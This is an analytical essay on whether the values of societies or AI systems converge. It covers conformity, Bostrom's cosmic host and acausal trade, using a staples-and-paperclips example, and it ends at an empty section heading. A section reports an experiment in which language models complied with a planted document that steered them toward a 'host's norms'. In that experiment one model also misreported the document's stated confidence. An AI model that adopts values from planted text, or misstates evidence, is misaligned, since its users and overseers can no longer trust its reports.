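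When experts estimate a fact, their reason for trusting each other is fairly clear. *On Reaching a Consensus Using Degroot's Iterative Pooling* says that experts who appreciate each other's skills are likely to modify their opinions when they learn what the others think. If there are moral truths, one society could appreciate another's skill at finding them. If there are none, the staple-makers might still trust a society whose reflected values are probably like their own. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* proposes something similar for ordinary learning, in which people give more weight to those whose preferences they expect to resemble theirs. They can infer these preferences from behaviour. For example, someone who takes five staples from a box of mostly paperclips probably likes staples. But a learner that doesn't yet know its own preferences can't compare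 them with anyone else's, so it has to judge similarity in some other way, perhaps by common origins or by agreement on questions it has already settled.

In both cases trust is a judgment about evidence, and averaging isn't always the right response to evidence. If two people are each 70% confident of something, averaging leaves them at 70%, but Easwaran and colleagues show that 84% may be justified. Averaging can be right when the agents are estimating a quantity. If the societies think there is a correct weight for paperclips and that each has made a noisy estimate of it, Bayes' rule can give exactly a weighted average of their estimates. The formula for patience is an average of this kind.

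Even then, the societies have no reason to average again. After the first exchange, each knows what the other thought. When the paperclip-makers move from 0.74 to 0.68, they are responding to a change they caused in the staple-makers' view. Unless the societies learn something new, for example about which of them reasons better, they should stop at 0.74 and 0.42. Moving on to the consensus at 0.63 needs another justification, such as the idea that ignoring a person's view is disrespectful as long as any disagreement remains. Respect might well be a reason to settle on a joint policy, but it is harder to see how it could be a reason to find paperclips more valuable.

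Bradley (2017), in *Learning from others*, argued that averaging is compatible with Bayesian reasoning only in trivial circumstances, but Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error that invalidates his main result. The objection to repeated averaging doesn't depend on that result.

*Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation* (Bradley, 2007) distinguishes aggregation, which combines people's opinions into a verdict for the group, from deliberation, in which people learn from one another and change their own opinions. If two societies adopted 0.63 as a rule for dividing their wire while still valuing paperclips at 0.9 and 0.1, they would have reached a consensus by aggregation, but their values would not have converged.

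### Conformity

Conformity can change people's values without giving them a reason to change them. Moutoussis and colleagues distinguish among people who treat others' choices as evidence, people who go along to win approval or avoid trouble, and people whose choices shift through a mechanical process such as priming, in which recent exposure to an idea makes it come to mind more easily. Someone who goes along for approval has a reason to *act* differently, but if they also come to want something different, that is usually a side effect.

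Copying alone can make agents' values converge. In a simple model, seven societies start out valuing staples and three valuing paperclips. Each year, a randomly chosen society adopts the value of another, also chosen at random. Eventually all ten will value the same thing, and nothing will change after that. The chance that they all end up valuing paperclips is 30%, the same as the initial share. An observer who arrived afterwards would find perfect agreement, but it would be no evidence of what any of the societies would have valued on reflection.

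Learning how others formed their values can remove the evidence those values provide without removing the pressure to conform. If the staple-makers learn that their neighbours chose paperclips by tossing a coin, the choice gives them no evidence, but the neighbours' disapproval is as unpleasant as before. They should also discount copies if they are looking for evidence, whereas a conformist will feel the pressure of a crowd however the crowd came to agree. Some agents may endorse conforming because they think a shared way of life is worth having whatever it consists of, and for them conforming is part of reflection. Most people, though, would be uneasy to learn that they held one of their deepest convictions only because their neighbours did.

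### Agents nobody has met

So far the staple-makers could see whom they were learning from. The suggestion that observing the cosmic host might change an agent's values is stranger, because nobody has observed it. Bostrom thinks it probably exists because there are several ways it could:

- If we live in a simulation, at least one simulator exists.
- If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, and an immense but finite universe would probably contain many. (He doubts that the part we can observe contains any others.)
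- Some theories of cosmic inflation predict a vast number of other universes, and string theory seems to allow for them.
- A deity would qualify.
- So would superintelligences that humans build later.

He adds the Self-Indication Assumption, a contested principle that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics would also mean there are many advanced civilisations in other branches of reality. But if each branch counts only in proportion to its quantum weight, the interpretation may not raise the expected amount of cosmic host.

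These possibilities lend some support to the existence of a host, but not all of them would make it a useful source of evidence about values. The values of a distant civilisation that evolved much as ours did might be some evidence of where our own reflection would lead. A simulator might have little in common with us. Superintelligences that humans build would have values that depend on ours or on our mistakes, so their agreement with us would partly reflect our influence on them.

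Bostrom's argument for deferring to the host's moral opinions assumes that moral truth is largely independent of what anyone wants. He also has prudential and other moral reasons for respecting the host's norms. He argues that humans are one species with an idiosyncratic evolutionary past and a troubled history, while members of the host surpass us in almost every other area of knowledge, so we have little reason to think we would be better than the average member at discovering what is right. This is hard to resist if skill in other subjects carries over to ethics. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis may doubt that it does, since a civilisation could be superb at physics and have no interest in moral truth.

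In practice, without any communication from the host, we seem able to learn what it thinks about morality only by thinking about morality ourselves. Suppose a philosopher has considered all the arguments she knows and is 60% confident that some principle is correct. She asks herself what a superintelligence would conclude, goes through the same arguments, and predicts that it would accept the principle. If she then raises her confidence to 80%, she has counted her own opinion twice.

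Bostrom replies that the exercise can still be useful. A person involved in a dispute may judge it better by imagining how it would look to someone with no stake in it, and we could similarly ask what observers with a different culture or evolutionary origin would think. This is good advice, but imagining an observer helps the philosopher remember to look for bias, and anything she finds that way comes from her own reasoning. Real evidence would have to come from elsewhere. A very advanced society could perhaps get it by simulating thousands of evolutionary histories and seeing which values their inhabitants settled on, which would be much more like observing other societies than imagining them.

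People also tend to assume that others are like them when they lack information. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) found that participants' own preferences temporarily affected how they learned about other people's, by setting their initial expectations. Assuming similarity is sensible when the other person is a fellow human and feedback will soon correct any mistakes. There is no feedback from the host, so the initial guess might never be corrected.

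Bostrom's alternative is to wait, keeping resources available for moral purposes until we hear from the host or come closer to being its equal. He also sees a problem with waiting, since the host might care about what we do now, and our descendants might know its views but not be inclined to act on them.

A more basic problem is that there may be no single opinion to defer to. Deference requires that at least some advanced civilisations have stable views about matters of this scale, that those views agree enough to form a single opinion, and that we or our successors could discover it. Even if each condition were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold would be only about 51%. Advanced civilisations may be indifferent to what happens elsewhere, hide from one another, or shut down for billions of years to wait for a colder universe in which computation is more efficient.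 Their thinking may include nothing we would recognise as reasoning about values. Octopuses are clever and have dextrous limbs, but they have developed nothing like human technology or, as far as anyone knows, human morality.

The definition of the host also builds in a bias. Its members are the entities whose preferences dominate, and civilisations don't come to dominate by having good values. Suppose that 100 advanced civilisations reflect, and 60 conclude that they should leave the rest of the universe alone while 40 conclude that they should expand. The 40 are likely to make up most of the host. Someone who learned only the host's opinion would infer that reflection leads civilisations to favour expansion, even though most of them rejected it.

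### When every mind looks to the others

If it is reasonable for humans to take account of other minds' conclusions, it may be reasonable for those minds to do the same. In that case, it is unclear where the conclusions come from.

The problem arises even when societies can see each other. Suppose a long line of societies would all reach the same reflected values on their own, either staples or paperclips, but none has finished reflecting. Each has a first impression, which is right 70% of the time, and announces its conclusion after hearing all the earlier ones. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it goes with its own impression.

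The first society announces its impression. If the second agrees, the third has heard two announcements in favour of, say, paperclips. Even if its own impression favours staples, it should say paperclips, because two impressions outweigh one. Every later society is in the same position and also says paperclips, whatever its own impression. Economists call this an information cascade. In this example, the line has about a 16% chance of settling permanently on the wrong value, however long it is. A visitor who found a thousand societies in agreement should be only 84% confident that they were right, the same as if there had been two. If the societies had announced their own first impressions instead of their conclusions, a thousand of them together would almost certainly have found the right answer.

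Minds that can't see each other and have to predict one another face a related difficulty. For example, 1,000 minds might each decide how much weight to give paperclips by putting 10% on their own leaning and 90% on their prediction of the average weight. If their predictions are accurate, the average weight *A* satisfies *A* = 0.1 × *L* + 0.9 × *A*, where *L* is the average of their leanings, so *A* = *L*. The minds cluster tightly around the average leaning, so independent thought still determines where they end up, even though each mind puts only 10% on its own leaning.

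If each mind relies entirely on its prediction of what the others value, the equation becomes *A* = *A*, and any value satisfies it. They could all love paperclips because they all expect one another to, and they could equally well have settled on staples. Relying on others a little less doesn't always remove the problem. If each mind adopts whichever value it expects the majority to hold, then a world where all of them love paperclips and one where all of them love staples are both stable, and only a strong independent leaning would move a mind away from either value. To choose between the two, the minds would need a common starting point, such as one option being more obvious or easier to describe, which would have nothing to do with its merits.

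Each mind also influences what the others observe. In the example with 1,000 minds, one that raises its own leaning by 0.5 raises the average by only 0.0005. An honest inquirer could ignore this influence, but an agent that already knows what it wants has a reason to exploit it. If the paperclip-makers lower their trust in the staple-makers from 0.2 to 0.05, and the staple-makers continue to trust them as before, repeated averaging ends at about 0.81 instead of 0.63, closer to the paperclip-makers' original view. A society that understood this might pretend to have finished reflecting, or refuse to listen, to pull everyone else towards its view. Those who suspected this would stop treating its conclusions as evidence. Agents can also predict each other to coordinate their actions, but this doesn't require any change in what they value.

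### An experiment with language models

An exploratory experiment in 2026 tested whether telling language models about a cosmic host would change their choices. The experimenter had models write 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each scenario, a model had to choose among answers that prioritized human welfare, reducing suffering or the host's norms. The models answered both without special instructions and after reading a long document that set out how an advanced AI should behave and assigned a 90% probability that the host and its norms exist. Most results come from three runs of each scenario.

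| Model | Change in the share of answers that favoured the host's norms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +10 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 |
| GPT-5.1 | a decrease |

With 30 scenarios, a change of 3 points is about one scenario, so the figures at the bottom of the table are hard to distinguish from noise. Claude Opus 4.5 changed its answers a good deal, but mostly from human welfare to reducing suffering. Gemini 3 Pro Preview moved 15 points away from the host when the document gave it a probability of only 10%, which is roughly what one would hope for from an agent that weighs evidence. But in two group discussions, the same model insisted that the 10% document expressed close to 90% confidence.

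The experiment can't show that any model reflected on the information and revised its values. The document made claims about the universe and described how to behave, so a model that only followed it would give the same answers as one it convinced. Some results suggest simple compliance. In one scenario, several models abandoned the host's norms because the document gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. A different document, which never mentioned the host and only recommended choosing policies that similar agents could all adopt, moved Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 25 points, more than the document about the host did. It also left out the rule about suffering, which may explain some of the difference, but a model evidently didn't need to learn anything about the host to side with it.

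A better test would keep the instructions the same and vary only the evidence. One version might report that a hundred civilisations had reached a moral view independently, and another that one had reached it and ninety-nine had copied it. A model that treated the report as evidence should respond more strongly to the independent civilisations, while one following the crowd should respond equally to both. The experimenter would then have to remove the report and check whether the model still chose differently.

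## How acausal trade works between agents who know their own values

An agent that has finished reflecting has no reason to let other minds change what it wants, but it may still have a reason to predict what they will do. Suppose the staple-makers and the paperclip-makers know exactly what they value, and live so far apart that no signal or shipment can pass between them. If each group cares about its product wherever it exists, the staple-makers might still make paperclips in their own region because they expect the paperclip-makers to be making staples in theirs.

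In 2017 the researcher Stuart Armstrong described the simplest version of this in a series of posts called *Acausal trade*. Agents sit in separate rooms and never meet. Each has fixed values, acts only in its own room, and may not know whether the other rooms have anyone in them. It can give up something it values in order to produce something that an agent in another room values. For the staple-makers, the reasoning might go as follows:

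1. They know that they want staples, and that a staple in a distant region matters to them as much as one at home.
2. From what they know about physics and the origin of life, they infer that a society of paperclip-makers probably exists elsewhere.
3. They infer that this society would like there to be paperclips in the staple-makers' region.
4. They predict that it will make staples if it expects them to make paperclips, but not otherwise.
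5. They make some paperclips.

The main difficulty is predicting how the paperclip-makers decide. If the paperclip-makers would make staples regardless, the staple-makers could have those staples without making any paperclips. If the paperclip-makers would never make staples, making paperclips for them would be a waste. A trade makes sense only if each society thinks the other's choice is correlated with its own.

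None of these steps changes a terminal value. The staple-makers make paperclips only for the staples they expect elsewhere, and would stop if they learned that the distant region was empty.

### A worked example

Suppose each society has 100 units of resources in its own region, and one unit of resources makes one unit of either product. For each region, a society takes the square root of the amount of its own product there, and it adds the two results to get the total value. Earlier staples in a region are therefore worth more to the staple-makers than later ones, so 25 units are worth 5 and 100 units are worth only 10.

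If each society makes only its own product, each gets √100 = 10. If both divide their resources evenly between the products, each gets √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1. The table gives the staple-makers' value first in each pair.

| | Paperclip-makers split | Paperclip-makers keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Staple-makers split** | 14.1, 14.1 | 7.1, 17.1 |
| **Staple-makers keep everything** | 17.1, 7.1 | 10, 10 |

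This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each society does about 2.9 better by keeping everything, whatever the other does, but both do better if both split than if both keep everything.

The gain comes entirely from diminishing returns. If the societies valued every unit equally, each would get 100 by ignoring the other and 50 + 50 = 100 by splitting, so neither would gain anything. They could still gain if each region's materials suited the other society's product, as with the thick and thin wire. If both societies valued paperclips, each would make them without a bargain, and both would get 10 + 10 = 20.

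### How strong the connection has to be

An evidential reasoner judges each option by what it would expect to happen if it chose that option. Let *a* be the probability that the paperclip-makers split if the staple-makers do, and *b* the probability that they split if the staple-makers don't. The staple-makers then compare:

- splitting: √50 + *a*√50
- keeping everything: 10 + *b*√50

Splitting is better when *a* − *b* is greater than (10 − √50)/√50 = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Splitting therefore has to raise the probability that the other society splits by more than about 41 percentage points.

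Trust alone is therefore not enough to make splitting worthwhile. If the staple-makers are 95% sure that the paperclip-makers will split regardless of what the staple-makers do, they lose 2.9 by splitting and gain nothing from it. If they instead think the probability is 50% when they split and 5% when they don't, splitting is worthwhile, even though they will get nothing back half the time.

Smaller gifts need a much weaker connection, because the first few units are the most valuable to the society that receives them, and the giving society gives up the units it values least.

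| Share of resources each gives | Cost to the giver | Value to the other society | Required rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 2.93 | 7.07 | 0.41 |

Under square-root values, if giving raises the probability of receiving an equal gift by *d*, whatever the size of the gift, the best share to give is *d*²/(1 + *d*²). That is half when *d* is 1, a fifth when it is 0.5, and about 1% when it is 0.1, so even a weak connection justifies a small gift.

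### Modelling a partner and resembling one

The two choices could be connected because the societies model each other. The staple-makers might simulate the paperclip-makers in detail and find that the paperclip-makers make staples for any society that would make paperclips in return. The paperclip-makers would check the staple-makers in the same way. This is what people usually mean by acausal trade.

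Cooperation could also arise because the societies reason alike. Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, relies on this similarity, so an agent doesn't need to model any particular partner. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) distinguishes ECL from acausal trade, in which an agent does something on condition that the other does something for it. An agent engaging in ECL only learns from its own choice what the other is likely to do.

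Caspar Oesterheld set out the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), starting from a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Anyone who answers C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and anyone who answers D adds $5 to their own. Each person gets $5 if they all answer D and $38 if they all answer C. The letter says the organiser picked them because they think alike about such problems. Suppose a player's answering C raises by *d* the probability that each of the other 19 does too. The player then gains an expected 38*d* dollars from the others but gives up $5, so answering C pays if *d* is greater than about 0.13. With only one other player, it could never pay, because that player can add at most $2.

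Oesterheld thinks civilisations in a very large universe may be in much the same position. One civilisation might care only about reducing suffering and have almost eliminated it at home. It could do 1 more unit of good by its own values, or 100 units by the values of distant agents who also care about art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, a civilisation that cares about interesting things may have run out of interesting things to make, but could still easily relieve plenty of suffering. If the two reason alike, each has grounds to help the other's cause.

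Acausal trade can work even when no agent can help the one that helps it. Suppose the staple-makers can help only the paperclip-makers, who can help only a society of glue-lovers, who can help only the staple-makers. If all three reason alike, each can treat its own decision to help as evidence that the others will help too, and so all three gain.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Johannes Treutlein suggests that humans might manage ECL, while acausal trade probably requires superhuman AI, but he sees no principled distinction between them. To know what their own choice indicates about the paperclip-makers, the staple-makers have to work out how a similar but not identical mind would respond to a similar but not identical problem, while that mind tries to work out the same thing about them. So an agent can't settle its beliefs about the others before choosing,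 because those beliefs are partly about how it chooses. This seems right, and it means that ECL still faces the hard part of acausal trade, even without simulations. The agents' terminal values stay fixed under either mechanism.

Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* says that ECL suggests we should "care more" about other actors' universe-wide values, including those of other humans and of evolved aliens. An agent that follows this advice will give those values more weight in its decisions. But if ECL is its only reason for doing so, it cares about them only for what it expects in return, as the staple-makers care about paperclips, and would stop if it no longer expected anything.

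### Very many agents

With only two societies, the staple-makers have to compare a certain loss at home with a possible gain abroad. In a universe with millions of societies, the loss at home hardly matters, but some of the distant reasoners who resemble the staple-makers are staple-makers themselves. If these also decide to split, the staple-makers lose 2.93 in each of their regions. For every paperclip society that splits, they gain 7.07. When the two kinds of society are equally common, splitting pays if

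(rise in the probability that a paperclip society splits) / (rise in the probability that another staple society splits) > 2.93/7.07 ≈ 0.41

The number is the same as before, but it is now a ratio, so both influences can be tiny. If the staple-makers' choice shifts each paperclip society's probability by 0.001 and each staple society's by 0.002, the ratio is 0.5 and they should split. Nguyen and Aldred likewise argue that small influences over very many agents can add up to a large one, provided the influences are at least somewhat independent. Otherwise the agent may have a small chance of influencing everyone and a large chance of influencing nobody.

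They also say that influence over exact copies makes no difference to what an agent should do, since copies share its values. That is true if the agent has nobody else to cooperate with. In the calculation above, however, copies weaken the case for splitting, because every copy that splits makes fewer staples.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AI systems, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. If the staple-makers' choice shifts other staple societies ten times as much as paperclip societies, they shouldn't split their resources evenly between staples and paperclips. They might still give about 1% to paperclips,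 but only if the first paperclips in a region are extremely valuable to the paperclip-makers. Under less generous assumptions, or if working out whom to help takes any resources, they should give nothing.

In Treutlein's model, each agent has a type, which covers its values and circumstances, and beliefs about how common other types are. In general, an agent gains from a compromise if it expects to receive more from agents of other types than it loses when agents of its own type compromise, weighting each amount by how common it thinks those agents are. Treutlein assumes that an agent's total value is the sum of the value it places on what happens in each region. This fits an agent that wants as much happiness as possible, but not one that wants high average happiness across the universe.

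### The objection from causal decision theory

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects, so the staple-makers should never split. They can't affect whether the paperclip-makers make staples, and keeping everything is worth 2.9 more in both columns of the table. A causal decision theorist can accept that splitting would be good news about the paperclip-makers and still think it foolish to give up value for news about something the staple-makers can't affect.

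The usual reply is to imagine two copies of the same computer program playing the game. If the program splits, both copies get 14.1, and if it keeps everything, both get 10. Neither copy can get 17.1, because that would require identical programs to make different choices. The argument for keeping everything compares outcomes within a column, but only the two outcomes in which the copies choose alike can occur.

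Sylvester Kollin, who wrote the decision theory part of Nguyen and Aldred's piece, adds a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You must take either Bet 1 or Bet 2, both of which are on the proposition that the past state of the world would cause you to take Bet 2.

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Take Bet 1** | win $10 | lose $1 |
| **Take Bet 2** | win $1 | lose $10 |

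Ahmed argues that causal decision theory recommends Bet 1, because it pays more in both columns and your choice has no effect on the past. But if the past causes our choices, the proposition is false whenever someone takes Bet 1, so they lose a dollar, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins one. Some philosophers question whether this is a genuine decision problem. Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that causal decision theory has a good deal of support among academics.

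Evidential decision theory also has a case where it seems to give bad advice. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a single condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Susan would enjoy smoking. Evidential reasoning appears to recommend that she abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the condition. This seems silly, since abstaining wouldn't protect her from cancer. Defenders of the theory answer that the condition would influence her choice by giving her a desire to smoke. Once she has noticed the desire, she already has the evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it.

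This defence, known as the tickle defence, may also weaken the case for acausal trade. The staple-makers can also observe their own reasoning, and if they already know everything about it that the paperclip-makers share, their final choice may give them no further evidence about what the paperclip-makers will do. In that case, *a* − *b* would be close to zero. Identical programs avoid this problem because their outputs have to match, but distant societies that merely resemble each other may not avoid it.

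Someone who can't decide between evidential and causal decision theory might still cooperate because so much is at stake if the evidential theory is right. William MacAskill and colleagues call this the evidentialist's wager. Suppose the staple-makers give the evidential theory a probability of only 10%, and believe that if they split, the probability of splitting rises by 0.5 in each of 1,000 paperclip societies and 1,000 other staple societies. If the evidential theory is right, splitting is worth about 2,070 to them (0.5 × 1,000 × (7.07 − 2.93), minus the loss at home). If the causal theory is right, they lose 2.9. Weighted by probability, the gain is about 207 and the loss about 2.6. The wager assumes that the two theories' verdicts can be measured on one scale, which is open to dispute. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable relying on the wager if one finds evidential reasoning absurd,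 but they don't think anyone should be that confident in causal decision theory.

### What makes a distant partner hard to trade with

Agents with unusual values have few trading partners. As Armstrong points out, distant agents know nothing about any particular society, though they may know roughly how often life evolves and what kinds of minds it tends to produce. If a love of staples is a rare accident, few distant agents will make staples in trade, and the staple-lovers can't contact them to say they exist. The staple-lovers may also know of a type of society that would be an ideal partner, but realise that such societies would consider staple-lovers too rare to bother with.

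Being unusual also weakens the incentive to cooperate. Armstrong imagines that humans put one person in charge of everything, and that this person's way of making decisions happens to be unconnected with other humans'. Distant agents base their expectations on ordinary humans, so they won't treat humanity's values any worse if this ruler ignores the bargain. The ruler may as well ignore it. Armstrong concludes that if every agent is unusual enough, there may be no acausal trade at all.

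The agents' goals also have to be compatible. In Armstrong's ideal case, one agent likes staples and another likes green things, so they both make green staples at almost no cost to either. An agent that likes blue things could make a similar deal with the staple-lover, but would compete with the one that likes green. An agent that wants less green in the world is directly opposed to the one that wants more, and the best it can offer may be to refrain from making things worse. (Threats can arise here too.)

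Some goals are hard to serve from a distance. Armstrong describes an agent that wants a network in which every member knows the name of every other. A distant partner can't add members to that network, because the new members could never learn the others' names. An agent that cares about average happiness might lose if a distant partner created more people who were happy but less so than average. Agents that simply want as much of something as possible are easy to trade with.

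The number of potential partners affects trade more than proportionally. Suppose each society is unsure whether the other exists but certain that the other, if it exists, will match whatever gift the society decides on. The probability that the other society exists then replaces *d* in the formula for the best gift.

| Probability that the other society exists | Share each gives | Expected gain to each |
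|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 4.14 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.18 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.05 |

When partners are ten times less likely to exist, the expected gain falls by a factor of about 83. There are fewer partners on average, and those that exist give less because they expect less back. Armstrong calls this the double decrease. The same effect follows from anything else that makes partners less likely, such as a higher chance that they refuse to cooperate.

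In Treutlein's model, the gains from trade also shrink as each agent becomes more confident that the others share its values. When value grows with the square root of resources, both types gain 41% if each believes that half of the other agents are of its type, but 0.6% if each believes that 90% are. The decline is slower when value grows with the logarithm of resources. If each region has a billion units of resources, the gains are about 93% when each believes that half are of its type and 9% when each believes that 90% are.

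### Choosing terms without talking

Real partners would rarely be as alike as two societies in mirror-image positions, for which an even split is an obvious bargain. Treutlein gives an example in which Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice equally values every unit spent on her goal, whoever spends it. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, so he gets √(2*r*) when either of them spends *r* units on it. If each ignores the other, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10 ≈ 3.16.

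They waste nothing if each spends the same amount on Bob's goal. Any amount between 1.25 and 2.5 units each leaves neither worse off than before. At 1.25, Alice gets 12.5 and Bob gains nothing, while at 2.5, Bob gets about 4.47 and Alice gains nothing. If Alice and Bob could talk, they would bargain over an amount in this range, but they have to settle on the same one without communicating.

Treutlein suggests that Alice and Bob might both think of the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. Here, each would spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, giving Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.84. The solution follows from a few simple axioms, so distant reasoners might independently find it natural. But other solutions also follow from plausible axioms. Armstrong expects large networks to include agents with different ideas of what is fair. Agents with the broadest ideas of fairness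 will probably end up in the largest networks but profit less from each partner.

The theory doesn't identify the right bargain. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, which is roughly a pattern of choices in which every agent does as well as it can, given what its own choice would indicate about the others. He proves that any outcome at least as good for every agent as the one without cooperation can be such an equilibrium. That includes every deal open to Alice and Bob, as well as no deal. The agents still need some reason to expect one another to choose the same equilibrium, and a group of them may be able to do better by leaving the general bargain and making its own. Treutlein also shows that agents who want to capture all the available gains must all maximise the same merged utility function, a weighted sum of everyone's values.

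### Why convergence leaves less to trade

To agree on terms, each agent must know what the others want, and it isn't obvious which of their values it should serve. A distant society may value paperclips now but come to value music after reflection. Oesterheld asks how far one should idealise other agents' preferences, for example by removing the effects of cognitive biases. If the society endorses its own reflection, it has reason to reward partners who serve its reflected values. If it intends to resist any change, it will want partners to serve its current values.

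Reflected values may also be easier to predict from far away. An agent in another region might work out where societies of a certain kind usually end up, even if it couldn't guess which fashions one of them is going through this century. But if reflection is strongly path-dependent, a distant partner can do little better than guess where it leads. Acausal trade is therefore easier when each agent would reach similar values whichever path its reflection took, though agents have less to trade if they also converge with each other.

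In the running example, suppose reflection leads each society to care somewhat about the other's product. The staple-makers value each region at 1 − *w* times the square root of its staples plus *w* times the square root of its paperclips, and the paperclip-makers swap these weights. Their values haven't converged at all at *w* = 0 and have converged completely at *w* = 0.5. Without a bargain, each society does what is best by its own values in its own region.

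| Weight on the other's product (*w*) | Share of resources each spends on the other's product without a bargain | Value to each without a bargain | Value to each if both split evenly | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 | 14.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 11.0 | 14.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 12.6 | 14.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 31% | 13.9 | 14.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

As the two societies' values converge, each makes more of the other's product because it values that product itself, so they gain less from a bargain. Once their values have converged completely, each would split its resources evenly even if it had never thought about the other. In this example, Davidson is right that agents whose values have converged would not need acausal trade.

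Convergence might instead mean that more and more societies adopt the same value while a few hold out. Treutlein considers a case in which everyone agrees that three quarters of agents are of one type and one quarter of another. On a scale where an agent gets 1 if every agent serves its values, the common type gets 0.75 without cooperation and the rare type gets 0.25. A version of the Nash solution raises these to about 0.92 and 0.39. The rare type gains more in proportion, so holding an uncommon value isn't always a disadvantage, provided that others know it exists. Because the common type can never get more than 1, it could gain at most about 1% from any bargain if it made up 99% of agents, and it could gain nothing if it made up all of them.

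Agents with the same values may still have to coordinate. Suppose two distant societies both want red paperclips and blue paperclips to exist somewhere, and each can make only one colour. Both get what they want if they predict each other and choose different colours. Neither gives anything up for the other's sake, so they are solving a shared problem rather than trading. Oesterheld says that agents with the same values wouldn't need to cooperate, except to coordinate.

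Two agents with indexical values, such as each wanting to survive, have not converged, so in principle they have something to trade. But as Nguyen and Aldred note, we can only help distant partners by doing things in the part of the universe we can affect. If the partners want to eat ice cream themselves, we can't help them. Acausal trade works for agents who care about what happens in places they will never visit, but those who care only about their own fortunes can neither give nor receive benefits this way.

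ECL in particular needs agents who reason alike about whether to cooperate but want different things. Oesterheld uses a version of the orthogonality thesis to argue that such agents exist. Someone who expects reason to lead all careful thinkers to the same values should think such agents are less likely. The more a distant mind reasons like the staple-makers, the stronger the evidence their choice provides about its choice, but if that person is right, the mind is also more likely to share their values and have nothing to trade. ECL therefore works best if agents' reasoning about how to act on their values is largely separate from their reasoning about what to value.

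## How to tell a change of values from a bargain

Suppose a paperclip society turns half its wire into staples. It may have bargained with a distant staple society, or it may have reflected and come to value both products equally. If value grows with the square root of what each region produces, both explanations predict an exactly even split, so an observer can't tell them apart by measuring output. The observer has to ask what the society would do if its circumstances changed.

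The most obvious test is to take away the trading partner. Suppose the paperclip-makers learn that no staple society exists, or that one exists but never makes paperclips for anybody. They will stop making staples if they were keeping a bargain, because they no longer have a reason to, but they will carry on if they value staples for their own sake.

These two discoveries can have different effects on a society that isn't bargaining. The paperclip-makers might make staples because they care about the staple-makers, much as a parent might buy toy trains for a child. They would stop if they learned that the staple-makers didn't exist, but not merely because they got nothing back. Or they might make staples because they took the staple-makers' long reflection as evidence that staples are worth wanting. In that case, they would have second thoughts if they learned that the staple-makers didn't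 exist, but not if they learned that the staple-makers gave nothing back.

The observer can also check whether the share of staples changes when the staple-makers' resources double. In a bargain, what each side gets usually depends on what it brings. If both sides settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the share of staples in every region rises from 50% to about 59%. (This is because the staple-makers, with 200 units, could get 14.1 on their own. An even split would give them only 2.9 more, while the paperclip-makers gained 7.1.) A society that values both products has no such reason to make more staples when somebody far away gains resources. It might make fewer, if it cares about the total number of staples in the universe and expects the staple-makers to supply more of them. So a rise in the share of staples suggests a bargain. If the share stays the same, that proves little, since the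 two sides may have agreed to split evenly whatever their resources.

Acausal trade also depends on each side's choice being evidence about the other's. Suppose the paperclip-makers hand a year's wire to an official who shares their values but makes decisions unlike anyone else. Her choice is no evidence about what the staple-makers will do. If the paperclip-makers make staples only as their side of a bargain, she will make only paperclips, which are worth 10 to them, compared with 7.1 from an even split. If they value both products equally, she will split the wire as before.

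| What the paperclip-makers learn | They are keeping a bargain | They value staples for their own sake | They care about the staple-makers | They took the staple-makers' view as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No staple society exists | Stop | Carry on | Stop | Reconsider |
| The staple-makers never reciprocate | Stop | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| The staple-makers' resources have doubled | Probably make more staples | Make the same or fewer | Make the same or fewer | Make the same or fewer |
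| Their own choice is no evidence about others | Stop | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |

Some agents, however, would keep a bargain with a partner who doesn't exist. Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, published on April Fools' Day 2018, describes a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tells you that he has tossed a coin. If it had landed tails, he would have given you $1,000,000, but only if he had predicted that you would give him $5 if it landed heads. It landed heads, and he asks for the $5. Most people would refuse, since they can no longer get the million. But anyone designing an agent before the toss would want it to pay, because an agent that pays gains almost $500,000 on average.

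Suppose that chance determined which of our two societies would ever exist, and the paperclip-makers won. They might still make some staples, because the staple-makers, had they won, would have made paperclips on the same condition. These paperclip-makers already know they are alone, so they pass the most obvious test even though they don't care about staples at all. To detect the bargain, an observer would have to ask whether they would make staples if a staple society had never been possible. That question is about a different past, so the observer could answer it only with a good model of how they reason.

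### Successors with a merged goal

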